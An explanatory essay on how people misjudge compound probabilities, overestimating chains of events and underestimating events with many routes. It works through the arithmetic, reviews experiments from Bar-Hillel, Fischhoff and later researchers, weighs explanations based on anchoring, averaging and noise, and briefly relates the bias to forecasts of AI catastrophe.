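# Overestimating chains of events and underestimating events with many routes: the evidence and its bearing on AI risk estimates

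## Chains, alternative routes and the correct arithmetic

A compound event combines several simpler ones. For example, a project may succeed only if every step goes right, and a machine may stop if any part breaks. Since at least the early 1970s, psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the probability of a compound event when every one of several things has to happen, and to underestimate it when any one of them would be enough.

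Nine out of ten marbles in a bag are red. Someone draws a marble seven times, putting it back after each draw. Each draw has a 90% chance of coming up red, but the chance of seven reds in a row is 48%, slightly worse than a coin toss. Most people expect the chance to be higher. In a betting experiment that Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a significant majority of subjects preferred to bet on the seven reds rather than on a single draw with an even chance.

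### Two kinds of compound event

A conjunctive event, or chain, occurs only if all of several stages occur. Getting seven reds in seven draws is a chain, and so is successfully launching a new product, Tversky and Kahneman's everyday example. A disjunctive event, or many-route event, occurs if at least one of several things occurs. For example, they note that a nuclear reactor or a human body malfunctions if any essential component fails. The stage probability is the probability of a single stage or route.

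The arithmetic is simplest when the stages are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probability of another. For a chain of *n* independent stages with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, the rule is to multiply:

$$P(\text{every stage occurs}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

If 1,000 people draw from the bag, about 900 of them get red on the first draw. About 810 of those get red again, and about 729 get a third red. The group shrinks by a tenth with each further draw, to 656, 590, 531 and finally 478. So the chance of seven reds is $0.9^7 = 0.478$.

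For "at least one", the tempting operation is addition, and it gives the wrong answer. Suppose now that only one marble in ten is red, and the question is whether seven draws will produce at least one red. Adding seven chances of 10% gives 70%. Eleven draws would give 110%, which is impossible. The sum is too large because it counts a run with two reds twice and a run with three reds three times. The correct method is to work out the chance that nothing happens and subtract it from 1:

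$$P(\text{at least one occurs}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

The probability of not drawing red is 0.9 on each draw and $0.9^7 = 0.478$ on all seven, so the probability of drawing at least one red is $1 - 0.478 = 0.522$.

The chain's probability (48%) is well below that of each stage (90%), while the many-route event's probability (52%) is well above that of each route (10%). Anyone whose estimates stay too close to the probability of a single stage or route will therefore overestimate the chain and underestimate the many-route event. Bar-Hillel (1973) reported this pattern in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, though why people's estimates stay so close is disputed.

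### One mistake, seen from two sides

The two answers, 0.478 and 0.522, add up to 1, and this is no accident. Either all seven stages of a chain succeed or at least one of them fails. There is no third possibility, so each of these events is the complement of the other:

$$P(\text{at least one stage fails}) = 1 - P(\text{every stage succeeds})$$

Suppose someone puts the chance of seven reds from the mostly red bag at 70%, and the chance of at least one white at 30%. The first figure is 22 points too high, so the second is 22 points too low. Likewise, someone who overestimates the chance that a plan will succeed underestimates, by the same amount, the chance that something in it will go wrong. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) draw this contrast between a plan's success, which takes a series of likely steps, and its failure, which can happen in many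 ways, each unlikely.

However, the argument assumes that a person's two judgments sum to 1, and they don't have to.

For numerical estimates the premise holds up well. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, notes that numerous studies, in many domains, have found sums of about 1 when people judge two events of which exactly one must occur. (With three or more such events the sums often run far above 1.) Tversky and Koehler (1994) made the two-way result part of *Support Theory*, their account of how people turn evidence into probabilities. On this account the judged probability of hypothesis A against its alternative B depends on the support *s* that a person sees for each:

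$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Swapping A and B leaves the denominator alone, so the two judgments must add up to 1 whatever the evidence.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, get the same sum from quite different assumptions. In their model, people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and misread each case with some small probability *d*. The average estimate for an event whose error-free value is *P* is then $P + d - 2dP$. If *d* is 0.1, an event with a value of 0.2 gets an average estimate of 0.26, and its complement, at 0.8, gets 0.74. The errors are equal and opposite, so the two estimates still sum to 1, as they do for every value of *P* and *d*.

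The premise holds less well when people answer in words instead of numbers. Windschitl gave 440 undergraduates short scenarios, including one about two candidates for a political award that only one could win. Some students read that both candidates looked strong, others that both looked weak. Half the design used a numerical scale and half a scale of eleven verbal phrases from "impossible" to "certain", with each answer scored from 0 to 10. On the numerical scale, the combined score for the two candidates rose only from 9.9 with weak evidence to 10.5 with strong evidence. On the verbal scale, it rose from 10.3 to 12.4. Students who answered in words could be confident in both candidates at once.

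Asking for numerical probabilities does not guarantee that they will sum to 1 either. In an earlier experiment by McKenzie, which Windschitl also discusses, participants learned the symptoms of two invented diseases. Some of them studied each disease separately instead of contrasting the two. Their probabilities for the two diseases tended to sum to more than 1 when a patient's symptoms fitted both, and to less than 1 when the symptoms fitted neither.

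So the mirror argument is reliable for numerical estimates in ordinary cases. It is a weaker guide to what people feel or say in words, because someone might well think a plan is "quite likely" to succeed and also that some step is "quite likely" to fail.

### Stages that depend on earlier stages

Putting each marble back keeps the draws independent. Few chains outside the laboratory are like that, and the rule for chains has to allow for it. For two stages:

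$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has occurred. In a longer chain, the probability used for each later stage is conditional on all the earlier stages having occurred.

A small change to the marble problem shows how much this can matter. Let the bag hold exactly ten marbles, nine red and one white, and let the drawn marbles stay out. Considered on its own, each of the seven draws still has a 90% chance of being red. But every red marble that leaves the bag makes the white one more likely to come next, and the conditional probabilities fall as the draws go on:

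$$\frac{9}{10} \times \frac{8}{9} \times \frac{7}{8} \times \frac{6}{7} \times \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{3}{10}$$

The chance of seven reds is now 30%. Multiplying seven 0.9s together would give 48%, even though 0.9 is the correct probability for each stage taken alone. Dependence can also make the chance of the whole chain higher than the product, when success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

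Drug development supplies a chain with real numbers in it. A new drug has to pass three phases of clinical trials and then win regulatory approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the success rates for 2014 to 2023:

| Stage | Success rate among drugs that reach it | Share of all Phase I drugs still in the running |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 47% |
| Phase II | 28% | 13.2% |
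| Phase III | 55% | 7.2% |
| Approval | 92% | 6.7% |

Each of these rates is already conditional on success in the earlier stages. The 55% for Phase III, for example, applies only to drugs that have passed Phases I and II. The four rates can therefore simply be multiplied, and the product matches the overall rate of 6.7% that Norstella reports. That is far below the lowest rate for any single stage, while the simple average of the four rates is about 55%.

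Many-route events need the same care. If $q_i$ is the probability of route *i* given that none of the earlier routes on the list has occurred, then

$$P(\text{at least one occurs}) = 1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_n)$$

and this holds whether or not the routes are independent.

### How this differs from the conjunction fallacy

Discussions of chains often run the bias together with a more famous finding, the conjunction fallacy. To commit the fallacy is to judge "A and B" more probable than A alone, or than B alone. That can never be right, since every case in which both occur is also a case in which each occurs:

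$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A), \qquad P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

The standard demonstration is the Linda problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the undergraduates, 85% picked the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and does not sound like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match.

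The effect does not appear with every character sketch. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, using Linda and a second character named James, and found no conjunction effect for James.

In the Linda problem, people put two probabilities in the wrong order, and we can see that mistake without knowing the true probability that Linda is a bank teller. Overestimating a chain is a mistake about size, and a person can make it without breaking the conjunction rule. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, explain the arithmetic with two boxes of marbles. Half the marbles in one box are black, as are 80% of those in the other, so the chance of drawing black from both is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. An answer of 0.60 commits the conjunction fallacy because it exceeds the 0.50 for the first box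 alone. An answer of 0.48 is a fifth too high but does not commit the fallacy.

Longer chains leave more room for this. With seven independent draws at 90%, the conjunction rule rules out only answers above 90%, so someone could overestimate the chance of all seven by more than 40 percentage points without breaking it. People can also commit the conjunction fallacy while underestimating the conjunction. Suppose the true probability of A is 10% and that of "A and B" is 6%. Someone who puts them at 2% and 5% has rated the conjunction as more likely than A, but has still underestimated it.

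Nilsson and colleagues distinguish coherence, which is whether an estimate fits the laws of probability, from correspondence, which is whether it is close to the true value. According to them, nearly all earlier research on conjunctions had tested coherence. A high rate of conjunction fallacies is therefore weak evidence about how much people overestimate the probability of a chain of events, and a person who avoids the fallacy may still overestimate it badly.

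Estimates can satisfy the conjunction rule and still be incoherent. *Naive Probability* (Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird, 2014) gives the example of someone who puts the chance of snow at 0.7, of freezing at 0.7, and of both together at 0.3. There is no conjunction fallacy, because the figure for both is lower than either of the others. But the three numbers imply a probability of −0.1 that it neither snows nor freezes. The estimate for both would have to be at least 0.4 to be coherent with the other two.

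### Judging the whole and calculating from the parts

People can estimate the probability of a compound event in two ways. They can judge the event as a whole, which gives a whole-event estimate, or judge each stage and combine the results by the rules above, which gives a calculated estimate. For example, an investor asked how many of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market might say "perhaps one in five" from general experience, while a colleague might look up the rates for the four stages and multiply them.

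Without prompting, people mostly do what the investor does. Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1983 that people do not normally calculate the probability of a compound event from the probabilities of its components. Khemlani and colleagues explain the difference by two mental systems. The intuitive system has no access to numbers and roughly averages conflicting evidence, so its estimate of the chance that a likely event and an unlikely one both happen falls between the two. A slower, deliberate system can do arithmetic on explicit estimates. Their participants also judged compound events faster when they had already estimated the components.

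The experiments on chains found that people overestimate the probability of the whole event. Someone who multiplies the stage probabilities correctly avoids error in combining them, so any remaining error must come from the stage probabilities themselves or from how the person accounts for dependence between stages.

Some forecasters estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe in a single overall judgment, while others split it into stages and multiply the probabilities. The bias applies directly only to the overall judgments, so it is not by itself evidence that a multiplied estimate is too high or too low.

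## The experiments that established the bias

Some of the experiments that established this bias had people choose between bets, and the researchers inferred from the choices which event people thought more likely. Others asked people directly for a probability. The choices show the direction of the error, but only the numerical answers show its size.

### Early experiments

In 1969 the psychologist Paul Slovic compared two gambles with the same chance of winning. One paid out if a single event with probability *p* occurred. The other paid out only if four events all occurred, each with probability $p^{1/4}$. For example, a single event with a 41% chance would match four events with an 80% chance each, since $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) reports that people were much more willing to play the four-event gamble.

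In *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice* (1971), Cohen, Chesnick and Haran studied situations in which success depends on a correct choice at each of several stages, such as a journey on which a traveller chooses a means of transport at every stage. When three events each had a probability of 0.5, their subjects put the chance of all three happening at 0.30 on average, while the correct answer is 0.125.

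Cohen and colleagues mention earlier experiments suggesting that many people add the probabilities of the stages when they should multiply them. But adding three probabilities of 0.50 gives 1.50, and the average answer was 0.30, which is lower than the probability of a single stage. On average, then, these people did lower their estimates to allow for the extra stages, but not nearly enough.

Other early work found much smaller errors. Crozier (1973), in *The Interaction of Value and Subjective Probability in Decision Making Under Risk*, reviews an experiment on everyday matters that Barclay and Beach published in 1972. In one question, people imagined that someone they knew would get a car for graduation, then estimated the chance that it would be a Chevrolet, the chance that it would be a Ford, and the chance that it would be one or the other. Barclay and Beach combined each person's estimates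 for the simple events and compared the result with that person's estimate for the compound event. Estimates that two events would both occur were only slightly too high, and the multiplication rule fitted them much better than addition did. Estimates that either event would occur were too low when the two events excluded each other, as with the two cars, and slightly too high when both could happen.

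Crozier notes that these experiments differed greatly in design, which makes the disagreement hard to resolve. The number of events may explain part of it. Barclay and Beach tested rules for pairs, and error can build up less over a pair than over a chain of three or seven events.

### Three bets with nearly even odds

The seven red marbles described earlier come from Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events*. Her subjects chose between a bet on a simple event and a bet on a compound one. There were three types of bet:

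| Bet | What has to happen | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Seven reds in seven draws from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Simple event | One red in one draw from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Many-route event | At least one red in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on the chain to betting on the simple event, and most preferred the simple event to the many-route event. Together, these majority preferences ranked the three bets in the reverse order of their actual probabilities.

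All three chances are close to one half, and only about two percentage points separate the options. People who judged the bets roughly right, with some random error in both directions, would therefore have split fairly evenly, so a clear majority for the wrong bet needs another explanation. The stage probabilities of 90% and 10% are far from the true answers, so if they pull people's judgments towards them, there is room for a large effect.

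The similar odds of Bar-Hillel's three bets also rule out some explanations based on taste. Crozier describes experiments in which people favoured particular probabilities, or riskier or safer gambles, even when this lowered their average return. If one bet had a 5% chance of paying and the other a 50% chance, someone might choose the first only because they liked long shots. For a fixed prize, the variance of a bet (the usual measure of its riskiness) is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 to two decimal places for all three bets.

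The drawback is that the mistake cost little. With a $10 prize, someone who picked the chain over the simple event gave up about 22 cents on average. A choice also shows only which event a person thinks is more likely. Someone who puts the chain at 51% makes the same choice as someone who puts it at 85%, so even if everyone chose the chain, we would not know how far people overestimate it.

Choices also depend on more than judged probability. *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk* compared people's certainty equivalents, the sure amounts they regard as just as good as a gamble, and found that people valued compound gambles differently from simple ones. A general like or dislike of compound bets would not explain Bar-Hillel's results, because people favored the chain but avoided the many-route bet, and both are compound. However, people may have a more specific taste for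 bets in which nearly every draw goes their way, which would fit the results.

People's choices between compound bets may also depend partly on how the experimenter pays them. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, tested whether people treat a lottery with several stages as equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. They found no violations of this equivalence when each person made a single choice and played it for money, but they did find violations when people made many choices and a random draw determined which one counted.

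### From marbles to plans and reactors

Tversky and Kahneman attributed Bar-Hillel's results to anchoring, as part of a general theory of intuitive judgment. They proposed that people often start from an available number and usually adjust it too little. In the marble problems that number is the probability of success at each stage, 90% or 10%, so anchoring would explain why people overestimate the chain and underestimate the event with many routes.

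Tversky and Kahneman supported the anchoring explanation with two experiments that did not involve compound events. In one, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They then judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

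The other experiment is closer to the problem of chains because it involved a long multiplication. High-school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people do the first few steps and then extrapolate too cautiously from the result. Someone using the same shortcut for seven draws at 90% might start with 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and adjust down only slightly, which would leave the estimate far above the correct 0.48.

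These experiments show that anchoring happens, but they don't prove that it caused the choices between bets, because other explanations, based on averaging or random error, predict mistakes in the same direction.

Tversky and Kahneman thought the bias had serious practical consequences, especially for planning. They expected people to be too optimistic about whether a plan will succeed or finish on time, and to underestimate the chance that a complex system such as a nuclear reactor will fail. Suppose a machine has 50 essential parts, each with an independent 2% chance of failing during the year. The chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Someone who starts from 2% would have to raise that estimate about 32-fold to reach the correct answer.

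This is a reasonable extension of the betting results, but Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the exact proportion of red marbles in each bag. A project manager has to estimate the probability of each stage and may get it wrong. If the manager is too pessimistic about each stage, that error could cancel or outweigh the optimism about the whole plan. Tversky and Kahneman wrote only that the direction of the bias can *sometimes* be inferred from the structure of an event.

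### How far people overestimate a chain

Crozier's own experiments compared the probabilities implied by people's valuations of gambles with the probabilities the same people stated. The two measures gave different results, and Crozier concluded that this kind of research needs both.

Fischhoff collected stated probabilities on a larger scale. He recruited participants mainly through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon, and 210 of them judged twelve sets of three spinners. Each spinner was a circle with a black sector, and the event occurred only if all three arrows stopped in the black. The true probability was 0.125 for four of the sets, 0.016 for another four and 0.002 for the rest. Sets with the same overall probability differed in their sector sizes. One of the 0.125 sets had three half-black spinners, and another had spinners that were 25%, 59.5% and 84.1% black.

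The task came in four versions, each for a different group:

- 62 people imagined all three spinners turning at once.
- 53 people imagined a lottery that paid $100 if all three arrows stopped in the black.
- 59 people imagined the same lottery with one spinner at a time, ending at the first miss.
- 36 people saw no spinners at all, just three events with stated percentages.

Fischhoff first checked whether people obeyed the conjunction rule. Only 22.3% never rated any of the twelve chains above its least likely part, even though he allowed the spinner groups a margin of 0.02 in case they misjudged the size of a sector. He classed the 45.2% who broke the rule no more than twice as coherent, and the 26.7% who broke it at least ten times as noncoherent. The average estimates were:

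| True probability | Everyone | Coherent people | Noncoherent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.322 | 0.149 | 0.528 |
| 0.016 | 0.135 | 0.039 | 0.303 |
| 0.002 | 0.077 | 0.015 | 0.194 |

The less likely the chain, the larger the relative overestimate. The average estimate across all participants is between two and three times the true probability when that probability is 0.125, and nearly forty times when it is 0.002. The error in percentage points shrinks from about 20 to between 7 and 8. The true probability falls by a factor of about 60 from the top row to the bottom, but the average estimate falls by a factor of only four. Estimates did not differ consistently between versions of the task.

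The noncoherent group's figures are high partly because Fischhoff selected these people for giving answers above the maximum the conjunction rule allows. The coherent group is a fairer test. Their average was nearly right for the 0.125 chains but at least five times too high for the 0.002 chains.

Coherent people's estimates also depended on how a set divided up its overall probability, which should have made no difference. When all three spinners were half black, they put the chance of winning at 0.202. For the set with the 25% spinner, they put it at 0.110, slightly below the true value of 0.125. Fischhoff passes on one suggestion, that these people started from the smallest probability in the set (0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second) and then adjusted downwards too little. Whatever the reason, careful people may not overestimate a chain with one conspicuously unlikely step. The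 pattern did not appear in the group that saw percentages instead of spinners.

To test whether people had trouble with chains or just with very small probabilities, Fischhoff also asked the three spinner groups to judge twelve single spinners. They were accurate for most of these, with group averages between 0.485 and 0.499 for a half-black spinner. For a spinner that was 0.002 black, the averages were between 0.007 and 0.010, which is too high but far below the 0.077 that people gave to chains with the same probability. For the sample as a whole, most of the error therefore came from combining the events. Coherent people, however, gave the chains an average of 0.015, not much more than people gave the single 0.002 spinner, so a good deal of their error at 0.002 came from a general difficulty with tiny probabilities.

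The sums people said they would pay followed the same pattern. Both lottery groups offered an average of 12 cents for a single spinner with a 0.002 chance of winning $100, and more than 60 cents for each of the chains with the same chance. The payments were imaginary, but Slovic's subjects had shown the same preference for a chain over an equally likely single event.

Fischhoff then reversed the task, giving people three blank spinners and asking them to colour part of each one black so that all three would come up black with a given probability. When the target was 25%, the black sectors averaged 39%, 38% and 39% of the circle, which gives a 5.6% chance. When the target was 2 in 1,000, people coloured about 3% of each circle, which gives a chance of about 3 in 100,000. In both cases, they greatly overestimated how often all three spinners would come up black.

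He also tested events with more meaning. In one study, 115 people judged the risk of illness from a landfill, which required chemicals to leak, someone to be exposed to them, and the exposure to cause illness. Spinners showed the probability of each stage. The average estimates were 0.297, 0.141 and 0.077, almost identical to those for the plain spinners and lotteries. It made no difference whether the person at risk was the participant or someone else.

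In another study, 43 of these people invented events to fit descriptions such as "an international event that has a 75% chance of occurring", and then judged the chance that three unrelated events would all happen. They rated the combination as more likely than the least likely of the three events 42.4% of the time. People who often broke the conjunction rule in the landfill task also tended to break it here, with a correlation of 0.58, so the error seems to depend more on the person than on the question.

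### The chance of at least one win

After the twelve sets, Fischhoff asked people to imagine playing all of them, and to give the probability that at least one would end with three arrows in the black. The correct answer is 0.455. The table compares people's whole-event estimates with the answers he calculated from their own estimates for the individual sets:

| Version of the task | Whole-event estimate | Calculated estimate |
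|---|---|---|
| Spinners | 0.535 | 0.741 |
| Lottery | 0.351 | 0.717 |
| Lottery, one spinner at a time | 0.444 | 0.785 |
| Stated percentages | 0.523 | 0.835 |

In every group, people thought a win less likely than their own estimates for each chain implied. However, two of their estimates for the whole event were above the true figure of 0.455 and two were below it. People had overestimated each chain, which should have pushed their answers well above 0.455. But they also underestimated how quickly twelve chances accumulate, which brought their answers back close to the true figure.

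The twelve single spinners give a cleaner test, because people had judged those fairly accurately. Their estimates for the individual spinners imply a 0.996 chance that at least one arrow would stop in the black if all twelve were spun, but their average answer was 0.67. That is lower than the average estimate of about 0.80 they had given for just one of the twelve, a spinner that was 84% black.

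The same people were much better at estimating how many of the twelve single spinners would succeed. They expected about four, close to the 3.6 that their estimates implied. They could add up the chances reasonably well but still failed to see that it was almost impossible for all twelve to fail.

With the three-spinner sets, participants overestimated even the expected number of wins. The correct figure is 0.57, but the group averages ranged from 3.1 to 3.6. The lottery group expected 3.55 wins on average but put the chance of any win at 35%. For one person to hold both beliefs consistently, a round with any wins would have to produce about ten on average.

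### Which results have held up

The overestimation of short chains has turned up repeatedly, with similar numbers each time. Fischhoff compared some of the average answers across experiments:

| Three events, each with probability | Correct answer | Cohen and colleagues | Bar-Hillel | Fischhoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.30 | – | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

All of these experiments gave people the probability of each stage, or showed it to them directly, and treated the events as independent. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence about how people combine known probabilities than about how they judge a real project with uncertain stages.

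The early evidence is weaker for underestimating events with many routes than for overestimating chains. Bar-Hillel's bets and Fischhoff's twelve single spinners both point to underestimation, but Barclay and Beach got mixed results. Researchers have also paid less attention to "or" events. The disjunction rule says that "A or B" must be at least as likely as A alone. *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) still described violations of this rule as relatively neglected compared with the conjunction fallacy. For example, the large preregistered replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues tested the conjunction fallacy but not Bar-Hillel's bets.

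## Why people misjudge compound events: anchoring, averaging and noise

Psychologists have offered three main explanations for these errors. The first is anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single stage and adjust it too little. The second is that people average the stage probabilities when they should multiply them. The third is noise, in which people reason correctly but misread their own memories at random, which pulls their estimates towards one half. All three can produce estimates that are too high for an unlikely chain and too low for a likely many-route event. The explanations differ in what they imply about other events and about how to improve people's estimates.

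### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring in words, but a simple formula captures the idea. If *s* is the starting number, *P* the correct answer and *a* the fraction of the distance between them that a person covers, then

$$\text{estimate} = s + a(P - s)$$

Someone judging the chance of drawing seven reds starts at 0.90 and should end at 0.478. Adjusting halfway gives 0.689. For at least one red from the bag that is 10% red, the starting point is 0.10 and the correct answer is 0.522. Adjusting halfway gives 0.311. Any value of *a* between 0 and 1 produces an overestimate of the chain and an underestimate of the many-route event.

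The formula does not explain how someone who cannot work out the correct answer decides when to stop adjusting. The psychologists Epley and Gilovich proposed that a person checks whether the starting number is plausible, moves away from it if it isn't, and repeats this until a number seems plausible. A range of numbers around the truth will seem plausible, so the person stops at the edge nearest the starting number. In the marble problem, a person might reject 0.9 and 0.8 and settle for 0.7.

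Adjusting away from an anchor takes time, so people in a hurry should stay closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a number about half or twice the real figure. One group had two minutes for 30 rivers and the other had unlimited time. The hints had a very large effect, with estimates averaging 1,567 km longer for high anchors than for low ones, although the rivers were about equally long. Time pressure did not significantly strengthen the effect.

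In the fourth study, 368 people answered questions such as how fast a house cat can run, either with a seven-second time limit or with no limit. The limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2, but anchoring was again no stronger. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

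The two middle studies are weaker tests because the anchoring effect was inconsistent or disappeared when people used a visual scale or chose between two answers instead of filling in a number, so time pressure had little to strengthen. In the river study, the hurried group answered much faster but did not report feeling more hurried. Still, Röseler and colleagues concluded that psychologists should discard the current version of the adjustment model. They think adjustment remains the most promising idea about anchoring, and suggest that people may move back and forth instead of steadily away from the anchor.

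None of these studies asked about compound events, and their anchors were numbers supplied by the experimenter. In a chain, the stage probability is relevant information, so people have good reason to start from it. Earlier experiments showed directly that estimates for chains stay close to the stage probabilities, and these studies did not test that finding. Their results do cast doubt on the explanation that people adjust step by step and stop too soon.

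### Averaging

On the averaging account, people combine the right numbers in the wrong way. For two stages, of which $p_L$ is the lower probability and $p_H$ the higher, the version that Nilsson and colleagues tested is

$$\text{estimate}(A \text{ and } B) = \beta\, p_L + (1-\beta)\, p_H, \qquad 0.5 \le \beta \le 1$$

The weight β gives the less likely stage more influence. With β = 0.8, stages with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 give an estimate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, while the correct answer is 0.40. A weighted average of two unequal numbers is always higher than the smaller one, so anyone who averages will commit the conjunction fallacy for every pair of unequal stages, unless random variation changes the estimate.

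For "A or B", the same family of models puts the larger weight on the more likely event. The estimate is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, while the correct answer is 0.90. The rough averaging that Khemlani and colleagues attribute to intuition works the same way for both kinds of question. With equal weights, it would give 0.65 for both "A and B" and "A or B".

People may average probabilities because it is easier than multiplying two decimals in their heads. A weighted average only requires adding a large part of the smaller number to a small part of the larger. Averaging also ranks chains surprisingly well. Sundh and Denrell's *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates* cites earlier work showing that when people know the stage probabilities only roughly, the weighted average correlates better with the true joint probability than the product does. But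 estimates can correlate well with the true probabilities and still be far from them in size. A manager who averages may be good at telling which of two plans is more likely to succeed, yet be far too optimistic about both.

The averaging account has trouble explaining answers about equally likely stages. If every stage has a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.9 however many stages there are. Yet when Cohen and colleagues asked about three events of 0.5, the mean answer was 0.30, which no weighted average of three 0.5s can produce. Perhaps some people average and others multiply. If 47% averaged and answered 0.5, and 53% multiplied and answered 0.125, the mean would be 0.30. But it would also be 0.30 if everyone started at 0.5 and moved 53% of the way to the correct answer. Researchers have to look at individual answers to tell these possibilities apart.

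Nilsson and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of Basel. In the first, 29 students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes and had to learn from the draws what share of the marbles in each box were solid or striped. They then estimated the chances of single draws and of pairs, such as a solid marble from the black box and a striped one from the green box. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus. Afterwards they watched the same number of draws again and made a second set of estimates.

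The students learned from the extra draws. The correlation between their estimates and the true probabilities rose from 0.62 to 0.79 for single draws and from 0.41 to 0.62 for pairs. But they overestimated the probability of pairs by an average of 0.18 in the first round and 0.17 in the second. Their average error for single draws was only 0.03 to 0.04, so most of the overestimate seems to have come from how they combined the probabilities.

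The second experiment made it easier for students to combine their estimates for single draws. Of 41 students, 20 could see their own latest estimate written on each box while they judged the pairs, and the other 21 had to rely on memory. Those relying on memory overestimated the probability of the pairs by 0.20 on average, while those who could see their estimates overestimated it by 0.08. Both groups' estimates for single draws were close to correct on average.

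The researchers tested whether each student followed the weighted average, with β fixed in advance at 0.8, or correct multiplication. In the first experiment, they excluded students whose repeated answers were too inconsistent to analyse.

| Students | Averaging fits better | Multiplication fits better |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first round | 14 | 5 |
| First experiment, second round | 13 | 8 |
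| Second experiment, from memory | 18 | 3 |
| Second experiment, own figures in view | 10 | 9 |

(One student in the last group fitted both equally well.)

The figures did not help everyone. By the last of three rounds, 8 of the 20 students who could see them committed the conjunction fallacy in fewer than 10% of their answers, and 6 committed it in more than 90%. Among students who averaged, the fallacy was more common with the figures in view than without them. Writing down the stage probabilities seems to help people who already know to multiply them, but for the rest it may only make the wrong calculation easier.

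This comparison tested averaging only against multiplication, so it does not rule out other wrong methods. Fisk and colleagues proposed one in which people start from the probability of one of the two events, usually the less likely one for "and" and the more likely one for "or". They then adjust it up or down by a more or less random amount, without directly using the other event's probability. This resembles anchoring, except that the adjustment may go in the wrong direction.

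They tested the idea on "or" as well as "and". In their first study, 80 people judged character sketches, including Linda's. Only the less likely event helped predict estimates of "A and B", and only the more likely event did so for "A or B". In the second study, 60 students judged pairs of weather events, such as cold and windy, and both events had some influence. The less likely event accounted for 41% of the variation in "and" estimates and the more likely one for 6%. For "or" estimates, the more likely event accounted for 38% and the less likely one for 16%.

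The researchers then analysed the 60 students one at a time:

| Events with a detectable influence on the student's estimates | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the less likely event | 27 | 12 |
| Only the more likely event | 3 | 11 |
| Both | 5 | 7 |
| Neither | 25 | 30 |

Few students seem to have used both events. When some people follow one event and others follow the other, their pooled estimates can look like a weighted average even if hardly anyone averaged. However, each student gave only 12 estimates of each kind, so a weight of 0.2 on the second event would be hard to detect. The two columns differ most clearly in which event students relied on. Most students with a detectable pattern for "and" relied on the event that matters more to the correct answer, but for "or" they were about equally likely to rely on either.

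### Noise

Costello and Watts believe that people need no special rule for compound events. Their formula for the average estimate, in which *d* is the chance of misreading a remembered case, is

$$\text{mean estimate} = (1-2d)P + d$$

Suppose someone recalls 100 days, of which 10 were icy, and misreads each day with a probability of 0.25. On average, they count 2.5 of the icy days as ice-free and 22.5 of the other 90 as icy, which gives a total of 30 icy days, three times the true number. Both kinds of day are equally likely to be misread, but there are many more days without ice.

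With *d* = 0.25, every average estimate lies half as far from 0.5 as it should. This applies to "cold and windy" and "cold or windy" as well as to "cold", because in the model each is a kind of day to count. The average error therefore depends only on an event's overall probability, not on how the event is built up from simpler ones.

The main evidence comes from sums in which the noise should cancel. Probability theory requires that

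$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

Under the noise model, each of the four estimates contains one *d*. Two of these are added and two are subtracted, so the sum should still average 0. Costello and Watts calculated the sum for 83 people who had judged 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 0.66. Yet the same people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of their judgments, and in 51% they rated "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts.

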